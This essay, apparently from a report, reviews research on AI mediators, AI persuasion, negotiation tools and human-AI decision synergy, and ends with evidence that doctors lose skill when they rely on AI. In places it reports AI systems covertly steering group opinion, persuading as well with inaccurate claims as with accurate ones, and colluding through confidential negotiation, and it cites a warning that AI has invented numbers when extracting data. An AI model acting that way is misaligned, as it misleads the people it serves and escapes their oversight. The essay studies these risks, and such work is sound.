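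Further training, the most effective remedy for the agents' mistakes, also depended on these conditions. It worked because Qwen could play the game repeatedly and learn from its costs. As Rittel and Webber pointed out, planners cannot undo a dam and try again. An AI system could practise on a simulated river basin instead, but it would also learn any mistakes in the simulation.

Real outcomes are a stricter test than a simulation. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes that Allen and McDonald's simulation has known payoffs, whereas real companies face outcomes that nobody yet knows. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde asked language models to predict which of 30 live crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The projects began after the models' training ended,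 so the models could not have read the results. The models made 870 comparisons between pairs of projects, and the best of them outperformed 346 managers and three investors. However, they only made predictions and did not have to run a venture, wait for the effects of their decisions or deal with rivals who responded to them.

Testing AI on a real system without following its recommendations would be safe, but it would reveal little about how well the AI handles feedback from its own decisions. Suppose a dam's software recommends a large release on Monday and the operator makes a small one. By Tuesday, the reservoir is higher than it would have been under the software's plan, so the software's next recommendation responds to the operator's decision instead of its own.

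A company could do this at moderate risk by letting AI agents order stock for a randomly chosen half of its warehouses for a year, within a spending limit, while its staff or existing software order for the rest. It would compare the two groups' costs and shortages, both on average and in the worst weeks. The agents would have to deal with late trucks, lost customers and suppliers with plans of their own. The trial would be a fair test of delegation for a problem with an agreed goal, but it would not show whether AI could help a river authority whose residents want different things.

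## Whether AI can help when people disagree about goals

Agreeing on a goal can take far longer than working out how to reach it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored urgent cases. The process took 20 years and several rounds of public consultation, and it led to a formula that weighed ten factors and that both doctors and patients praised. Several of these researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have built an AI mediator that tries to find common ground in minutes.

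### The Habermas Machine

The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five. It works as follows:

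1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the drafts that do best. The members then rank these drafts themselves.
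5. The members privately criticize the winning draft, the system writes new drafts that respond to the criticisms, and the members rank those.

The way the system combines rankings favours compromises. Suppose it predicts these rankings for five residents of a flood-prone town.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Raise the levee | Raise the levee and compensate farmers | Buy out riverside homes |
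| Two | Buy out riverside homes | Raise the levee and compensate farmers | Raise the levee |
| One | Raise the levee and compensate farmers | Raise the levee | Buy out riverside homes |

Only one resident ranks the levee with compensation first. But three of the five prefer it to each of the other drafts, so it wins if the system compares the drafts in pairs. This method also stops several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

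### What the first experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. But the mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

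The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. After the discussions, scores rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

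The gain may come more from the procedure than from the AI. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. A human mediator who collects everyone's views privately and then drafts a proposal might achieve a similar result, though more slowly.

The machine's statements took account of minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 per cent. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

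The researchers also held three weekly online sessions with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The machine therefore helped with some disputes, but views did not change on Brexit, one of the most entrenched. Participants also only had to approve a paragraph, and none of them lost a house or a field by doing so.

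### Later tests, criticisms and uses

A later experiment at Google DeepMind had less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put AI facilitators into live text chats. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and each member proposed a division before and after. In all, 879 people took part and decided how to donate $7,200. The larger of two studies compared discussions that had no facilitator, one that mainly summarized, or one that tried to correct problems such as agreeing too early.

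Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. People still preferred to have one, mainly because they felt it included everyone. However, the transcripts showed that members took part as unequally as before. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. A shift of that size would move €550,000 of a €10 million flood budget. People reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the result, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that a tool is neutral.

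Unlike the Habermas Machine, the facilitators in this experiment were ordinary language models with written instructions, and they did not collect private opinions or simulate an election. Groups whose members agreed more also had more say over the real donations, so people had a reason to agree even without help. Parisi and colleagues did not plan their analysis of the charities' shares in advance, and they did not test human facilitators, who might have shifted the money just as much.

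Other critics question whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion organized around reaching consensus, and that a machine built to maximize approval may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers' choice of training data, target and voting method already reflects a view of what discussion is for. Tessler and colleagues had considered the question in their 2024 paper, where they wrote that a group statement can record a continuing disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

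The Habermas Machine does not check facts or inform participants, so a group that misunderstands how a levee works may agree on a bad plan. Using AI to facilitate may also make the group less representative, even if the process is fair to those who take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

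Most work outside these experiments has involved simpler tools. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* (2025) describes a Utrecht University project in which farmers, cities and shipping interests evaluate AI-generated flood protection strategies for the Netherlands. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), a study that tests language models as facilitators, cites earlier work in which AI agents helped people find agreement in discussions across five Afghan cities.

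*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a successor to the Habermas Machine in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The paper observes that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would save them that effort. However, people who leave the discussion to a representative may not notice its mistakes, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group can reject a statement if the system has misjudged their views.

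### Automated negotiation and treaty verification

People with different goals can sometimes make a deal that gives each side enough of what it wants. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI might find such deals. Each side would tell its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which could receive confidential information from each side without passing it on. They would then bring back a proposal for approval.

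Suppose a town would pay farmers up to €8 million for the right to flood their fields in an emergency, and the farmers would accept as little as €5 million. In ordinary bargaining, both sides hide these figures and may never discover that a deal is possible. A mediator that knew both could propose €6.5 million, halfway between them. But if the farmers claimed to need €7 million, the halfway point would rise to €7.5 million. If the town also claimed it could pay only €6 million, the mediator would find no deal. Forethought acknowledges that no design can remove every incentive to mislead the mediator without giving up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which people rarely gain by lying or can't easily tell when they would.

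After two sides reach an agreement, each may need to verify that the other keeps its promise. Suppose a country upstream has promised to leave space in its reservoirs during the flood season but refuses to show its neighbour the records of its power stations. The two countries could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine all the records and report its answers, along with any signs that someone had withheld data or tried to mislead it. The operators would then delete the records from the auditor's servers. In an earlier paper, Forethought suggested that AI could also enforce some parts of a treaty.

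The hard part is making sure that the records are real and that the auditor can't leak them. For a reservoir, the neighbour could also compare the report with satellite images and its own river gauges. There are fewer independent ways to check a promise not to develop a weapon in a laboratory. Forethought ranks six technologies roughly by feasibility and puts confidential verification last. It suggests starting with lower-stakes work such as financial audits, and says that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation would need. For early trials of negotiation, it suggests questions such as what temperature to keep an office.

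The tests that the Stockholm Resilience Centre describes were simulations. In AI for Global Climate Cooperation, one program searches for good rules for climate negotiations while simulated countries learn to do as well as they can under those rules. The AI Economist used the same approach for taxes and subsidies, and the policy it learned produced more total welfare and less inequality than several established policies. These results show that AI can search for good rules once researchers have decided what each simulated party wants. But real governments disagree internally about what they want, and they can leave the talks.

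### Modelling stakeholders and winning them over

Grisogono hopes that AI could model the people with a stake in a decision and "devise strategies to win them over". That depends on whether AI can predict what people will accept, and on how it would use those predictions.

The Habermas Machine is some of the best evidence that such predictions can help, since its simulated election relies on them. But it uses an opinion each person has just written to predict their reaction to a paragraph, and real people then vote on the result. Simulating a whole discussion is harder. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents, given the beliefs that real participants had brought to a discussion, reached full consensus far more often than the human groups had. Much of the difference arose because some people hadn't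 taken part in their discussions, but a substantial gap remained in groups where everyone had.

The task in that experiment was a puzzle with a correct answer, and most of the tests used a single model, so the gap might differ in a dispute about values. The Stockholm Resilience Centre adds that simulated people can reproduce stereotypes from the training data, especially of marginalized groups, and that users may not be able to tell when this matters. A river authority that tested a compensation plan on simulated farmers could wrongly conclude that real farmers would accept it.

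People can win over an opponent by changing the plan, for example by paying farmers more or flooding fewer fields, or by changing the opponent's mind. A farmer might support a levee after learning how the last flood spread, and that isn't manipulation. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it depends on false claims, a hidden sponsor or a person's fears and weaknesses. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the farmer knew exactly what the system was doing and why.

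Even a tool that only explains or summarizes can fail this test. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the AI system Grok to explain posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations favoured the pro-life side, although readers who ask for an explanation have no reason to expect an argument. The researchers traced this bias to one part of X's instructions to the model. In their simulations, biases of this kind grew as they spread through a social network and shifted overall opinion.

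### AI against expert persuaders

AI can also change minds by arguing openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

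In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an AI chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the persuasive AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
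|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and they could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small and not statistically significant.

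The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. So a system like this could leave residents better informed about a levee or badly misled, depending on how carefully its developers and users made sure its claims were accurate.

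In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, mostly about ten months after the policy discussions. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the human conversations. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long, but it might matter if it happened the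 day before a vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger or more lasting effect.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Residents in a dispute over a levee often know one another. They might refuse to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes, and they might trust a neighbour more than a chatbot, even a well-informed one.

### Who gains from better coordination

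Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns or governments might get the best systems first. Even if everyone had equal access, the developers could decide which positions their systems argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one.

Forethought similarly warns that coordination tools could help "small cliques" gain power and keep it at the expense of everyone else. AI companies might use confidential negotiation to collude, and a few officials might use it to plan a coup. Tools that make commitments binding could also make an extortionist's threats credible, or lock a society into a choice it later regrets.

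Easier communication should in principle help large groups most. Five property developers form only 10 pairs who might need to talk, while 5,000 farmers form about 12.5 million. An AI facilitator that could find out what all the farmers want would remove an obstacle the developers don't face. But if the developers can afford such tools years earlier, or can make a confidential deal with officials, the farmers may learn of the developers' plan only when it is too late to stop it.

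Forethought proposes safeguards including open processes, wide access, and public or charitable funding for uses the market neglects. It also suggests that AI could strengthen democratic oversight by comparing an institution's public claims with its internal records and reporting contradictions without publishing the records. An oversight body would need the legal power to demand those records, and the institution might falsify them.

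*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) considers whether the rules that restrain human cartels, such as penalties, leniency for those who report a conspiracy, and regular audits, could work for AI agents. But it may be hard to tell which agent started a scheme, and people can copy or modify an agent that has been caught. It is also hard to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, among people as well as AI agents. For example, a private agreement between two towns may protect both from floods or send the water to a third.

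Secrecy is the hardest feature to regulate because it lets parties reveal what they would really accept but also hides the deal from the people it will harm. One compromise would be to keep the negotiation private but publish the proposed agreement early enough for anyone affected to object before it takes effect.

### How to tell agreement from steering

A tool can bring people's views closer together with or without moving the group towards one side. Suppose five residents each say what share of a flood budget should go to the levee, then discuss it using one of two AI mediators.

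| | Shares the residents want | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% | 50% | 60 points |
| After using mediator A | 45%, 48%, 50%, 52%, 55% | 50% | 10 points |
| After using mediator B | 65%, 68%, 70%, 72%, 75% | 70% | 10 points |

Both mediators produce the same amount of agreement, but with mediator B the average also rises by 20 points. Mediator B may have steered the residents, or they may have learned something that made the levee more attractive. The same doubt applies to the changes in opinion about prisons and asylum in the Habermas Machine experiment. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side that the machine's statements favoured and found no clear evidence of this, though that doesn't rule out a bias.

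A better test would give many similar groups the same question and background facts, and randomly assign each group an AI mediator, a professional human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators would come from different developers. Some groups would instead get an AI mediator secretly instructed to favour one side, to check that the test could detect steering, and the researchers would tell those groups afterwards. If groups with ordinary AI mediators narrowed their differences more than groups with no mediator, and their average view ended up close to that of groups with human mediators, that would be good evidence that the AI helped people agree without steering them. Comparing AI systems only with one another would not be enough, since they might share a bias from similar training data.

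The researchers would also need to ask people again months later, after showing them how the system had used their opinions and what it had left out. If people no longer agreed, that would suggest they had been swept along. Finally, the decision would have to require somebody to give something up. Farmers who take their own legal advice and then sign a contract that says which of their fields will flood provide much stronger evidence of agreement than volunteers who endorse a paragraph online.

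## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

Suppose a dam operator makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, and flood software makes the right one 85 per cent of the time. With the software's advice, the operator is right 80 per cent of the time. This is augmentation without synergy, because the pair does 10 points better than the operator alone but 5 points worse than the software alone. An authority that only compared the operator's results before and after buying the software would call it a success and not notice that the software alone would have done better.

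To show that AI helps people, supporters of augmentation need only show that people do better with AI than without it. To answer those who want people to step back and let AI decide, they must also show that people with AI do better than AI alone, unless they rely on other reasons for keeping people involved, such as accountability. Researchers have made the first comparison in hundreds of experiments and the second in far fewer.

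### Hedges' g

Some experiments measure accuracy, others speed or the quality of an essay, so anyone who wants to combine them needs a common unit. The usual choice is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of pairs − average score of people alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. *J* corrects for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate the difference. *J* is about 0.98 for two groups of 20 and gets closer to 1 as the groups grow.

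A *g* of 0.5 means the average pair scored half a standard deviation higher than the average person working alone. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, pairs average 75. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair does better than about 69 per cent of the people working alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The practical value depends on how widely scores vary. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a *g* of 0.5 would be a gain of 1 point.

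### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large study of this question. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from many studies, and it covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

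The result depended on which partner was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI, pairs did better than both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone beat people, pairs did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis describes, show both patterns with the same interface and AI systems of equal accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

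The kind of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They did better on average when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that average came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do well, which may explain the difference. Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence did not significantly change how well pairs did.

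Comparing a person and AI working together with the better of the two alone is a strict test, because the experimenters learned which was better only after measuring both. A dam authority choosing between its operator and new software may not know which is better. If it could easily pick the worse one, using both might still be sensible, even if together they do slightly worse than the better one alone.

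### The October 2026 update

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these experiments used simple programs that sort cases into categories, so the results might not hold for language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Almost none of its studies were in the first review.

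| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pairs compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 (370 results) | *g* = 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Pairs compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 (370 results) | *g* = −0.35 (171 results) |

The pattern is the same, so a more capable kind of AI did not by itself produce synergy. The shortfall is larger, but its confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the old one, so the difference does not show that pairs are getting worse. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

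Only 9 per cent of the results, from 54 experiments, allow the comparison with AI alone, because the other researchers never measured how the AI would have done by itself. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it had 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Without the score for GPT-4 alone, the trial would seem to show that GPT-4 was of little use for diagnosis.

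### How AI agents ran the review

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their method in advance and then delegated nearly all the work to AI agents:

1. The researchers assembled 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. An agent looked up every paper that cited an included study or that an included study cited, which produced 15,495 records.
3. A second agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
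4. A third looked for the full texts and accepted 420 papers that reported an experiment with a measured result for people alone and for people with AI.
5. An agent copied out the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants, and the system combined them.

The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the published figures will change as new studies appear.

In what they call a sanity check, the researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each of three steps: screening, full-text review and data extraction. An auditing agent built on a different company's model then checked its own random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

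These samples are too small to prove much. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Utah's prescriptions, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with an error rate of up to 10 per cent, or 42 of the 420 papers. Missing studies are even harder to detect. If the screening agent wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the 13,092 papers it discarded, the review would be missing more than 650 papers that deserved a full reading, and a random sample of 30 discarded papers would contain about one of them. The auditing agent might also make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI is less reliable at extracting data than at screening, and that AI has left out outcomes and invented numbers.

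The best reason to trust the main result is that a 2024 review of a different set of studies reached a similar one. The update's narrower findings, such as which ways of working are best, lack this support and deserve more caution.

### What a pair has to get right

A pair can do better than either partner alone only if each sometimes corrects the other. The table shows one way the dam operator and the software could reach their 80 per cent. The operator judges each case first, then sees the software's advice and makes a final decision.

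| Who was right at first | Decisions | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the software | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Only the operator | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The pair scored 10 points more than the operator alone because the operator switched from a wrong answer to a right one 14 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 4 times. It scored 5 points less than the software alone because the operator wrongly overruled the software 11 times and rightly overruled it 6 times. If the operator had accepted 20 of the 25 good recommendations and still rejected 6 of the 10 bad ones, the pair would have scored 86, one point more than the software. The pair could have scored at most 95, because in five cases neither the operator nor the software initially had the right answer.

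Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this holds in general for yes-or-no questions. They define two conditions:

- Human correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

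When the pair always keeps an answer that both partners gave, it achieves synergy if and only if both conditions hold. If the AI is the more accurate partner, only human correction needs to be checked, because it then implies the other condition. The operator in the table does not meet the human correction condition, because the software was wrong in only 6 of the 17 cases where the operator overruled it.

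The authors compared the theory with data from seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctors rightly overruled the AI | Doctors wrongly overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
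| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors and AI did better together than either did alone in the last three studies, where doctors were right more often than not when they overruled the AI. Doctors alone were also at least slightly better than the AI in all three, as in the 2024 meta-analysis. The X-ray result is the least certain, because the study used only 12 images and doctors sometimes changed their answer even though the AI agreed with it.

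### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Campagner and colleagues call the first four results a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI system is much better than its users, people defer to it and stop correcting its mistakes. But in their own data from those four studies, doctors erred far more often by trusting themselves too much than by trusting the AI too much. They rejected correct advice and kept a wrong answer 1,339 times, and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times.

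*Beyond AI advice*, which covers more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, reports similar results. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Because the AI was usually right when they disagreed, people lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they saved by rejecting bad advice.

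Telling people to trust AI more would lead them to reject less of its correct advice but accept more of its wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that presented AI advice in four ways. People followed 68 per cent of the correct advice when it was presented in one way and 77 per cent in another, but the share of wrong advice they overruled was 44 per cent in the first and 35 per cent in the second. In the second, people followed the advice more often but were no better at telling when it was right.

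Overreliance can also be severe. In a mammography study that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. In the seven medical studies, by contrast, doctors settled on a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which probably made them less willing to change their minds. An operator who sees the software's recommendation first may instead rely on it too much.

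One remedy is the tiebreaker procedure from *Beyond AI advice*, which spares people from having to judge the AI's advice. The tiebreaker, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer, sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases in which it was right, and the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people advice. But it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and tiebreakers rejected 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, fewer than advised people did. On these averages, the procedure settles disagreements about as well as always following the AI would, so it removes most of the loss but doesn't reliably make people and AI together do better than either alone.

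### Dividing the work

In over 95 per cent of the human–AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. When both answer the whole question, the person has to settle every disagreement. Dividing the task so that each does the part they are better at could avoid this, but only three of the experiments assigned the parts in advance. On average, those pairs did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss.

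The 2026 update, which has more evidence, found larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.005) and better results relative to the stronger partner (*p* = 0.031) in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature being tested had no effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. They tested many features one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. Someone who tests ten features that make no difference has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one *p*-value below 0.05. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or more skilled people. Researchers would have to assign the division of work at random to find out whether the division itself helps.

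An experiment with GPT-5 mini shows how hard it is to divide work well between people and AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the model and more than 420 online participants questions on science, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of a few people was right 49.9 per cent. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have reached only about 78 per cent. The researchers tested a rule based on each side's confidence, which reached 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points better than the model alone. The gain was small because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

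Xu and colleagues then had the model split its least certain questions into parts, answer the parts it was sure of and pass the rest to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual searches. It did not help them spot deception. The researchers think the model split those questions into parts about what a conversation covered, rather than whether anyone in it was being deceptive. The gains are uncertain because the results rest on only 122 of these hard questions, from eight sources.

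A complex problem is especially hard to split because, as Grisogono observes, the partial solutions interact. If the software managed one half of a river basin and the operator managed the other, their plans could conflict at the boundary. Dividing by kind of work is more promising. The software could calculate how high the water will rise under each plan, and people could decide which land to protect. People would still need to know the software's weaknesses, and the software would need information about theirs. Margondai and colleagues describe consultants who worked about 25 per cent faster with AI on tasks it could do well, but were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly on a task just beyond its abilities.

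### From short experiments to problems that last for years

In a typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and were never told whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these conditions gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with feedback on the outcome. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the pair tended to do better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (*g* = 0.30). When they received explanations without feedback, the pair clearly did worse (*g* = −0.31). None of these experiments randomized the feedback, and the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, so the benefit is promising but not established.

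Short experiments may underestimate how well people work with AI in some jobs and overestimate it in others. A dam operator who sets the gates every day sees the river's response within hours and could learn over several years which of the software's recommendations to doubt. But as Berger and colleagues note, slow or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A planner who decides where to build houses may therefore improve little with extra years of working with AI, and may lose skill in the meantime.

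Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure when a few errors are catastrophic, as in the earlier example of the dam operator who was out of practice when a flood came. A person and an AI working together may make more errors than the AI alone and still be the better choice if they avoid the worst ones. Those errors are rare, so a test of 30 cases would probably miss them.

All these experiments also had an agreed way to score the result, which wicked problems lack. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives urban planning as an example of a field where people disagree even about what the problem is. If residents disagree about whether a plan is good, nobody can calculate whether a planner and an AI system chose better together than either would have alone.

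The experiments are therefore most informative about the tame parts of a complex problem, where decisions are frequent and results come quickly. In those parts, if the AI is clearly more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule it will probably lower average accuracy, unless they have learned where it fails. People's impressions are a poor guide to whether AI is helping them. In a trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A dam authority could instead have its operators write down their own choice before they see the software's, and later count how often they were right to overrule it. This might give a useful answer about gate settings within a year or two, but for the siting of a levee, the first count would not be possible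 until most of the people who made the decision had retired.

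## Whether people who rely on AI can still check it

Counting how often an operator rightly overrules the flood software is useful only if the operator can still judge a gate setting without the software. That requires the skill to predict what the river will do and enough attention to use that skill. Bainbridge expected automation to erode operators' skill, and Mitchell and colleagues expect AI agents to erode attention as well. Researchers have started to measure both effects, mostly among doctors and programmers.

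### Doctors looking for growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided work before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI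 arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients on the days without AI in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was better than their unaided results in the same months but no better than their results before AI was introduced. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that AI had raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way.

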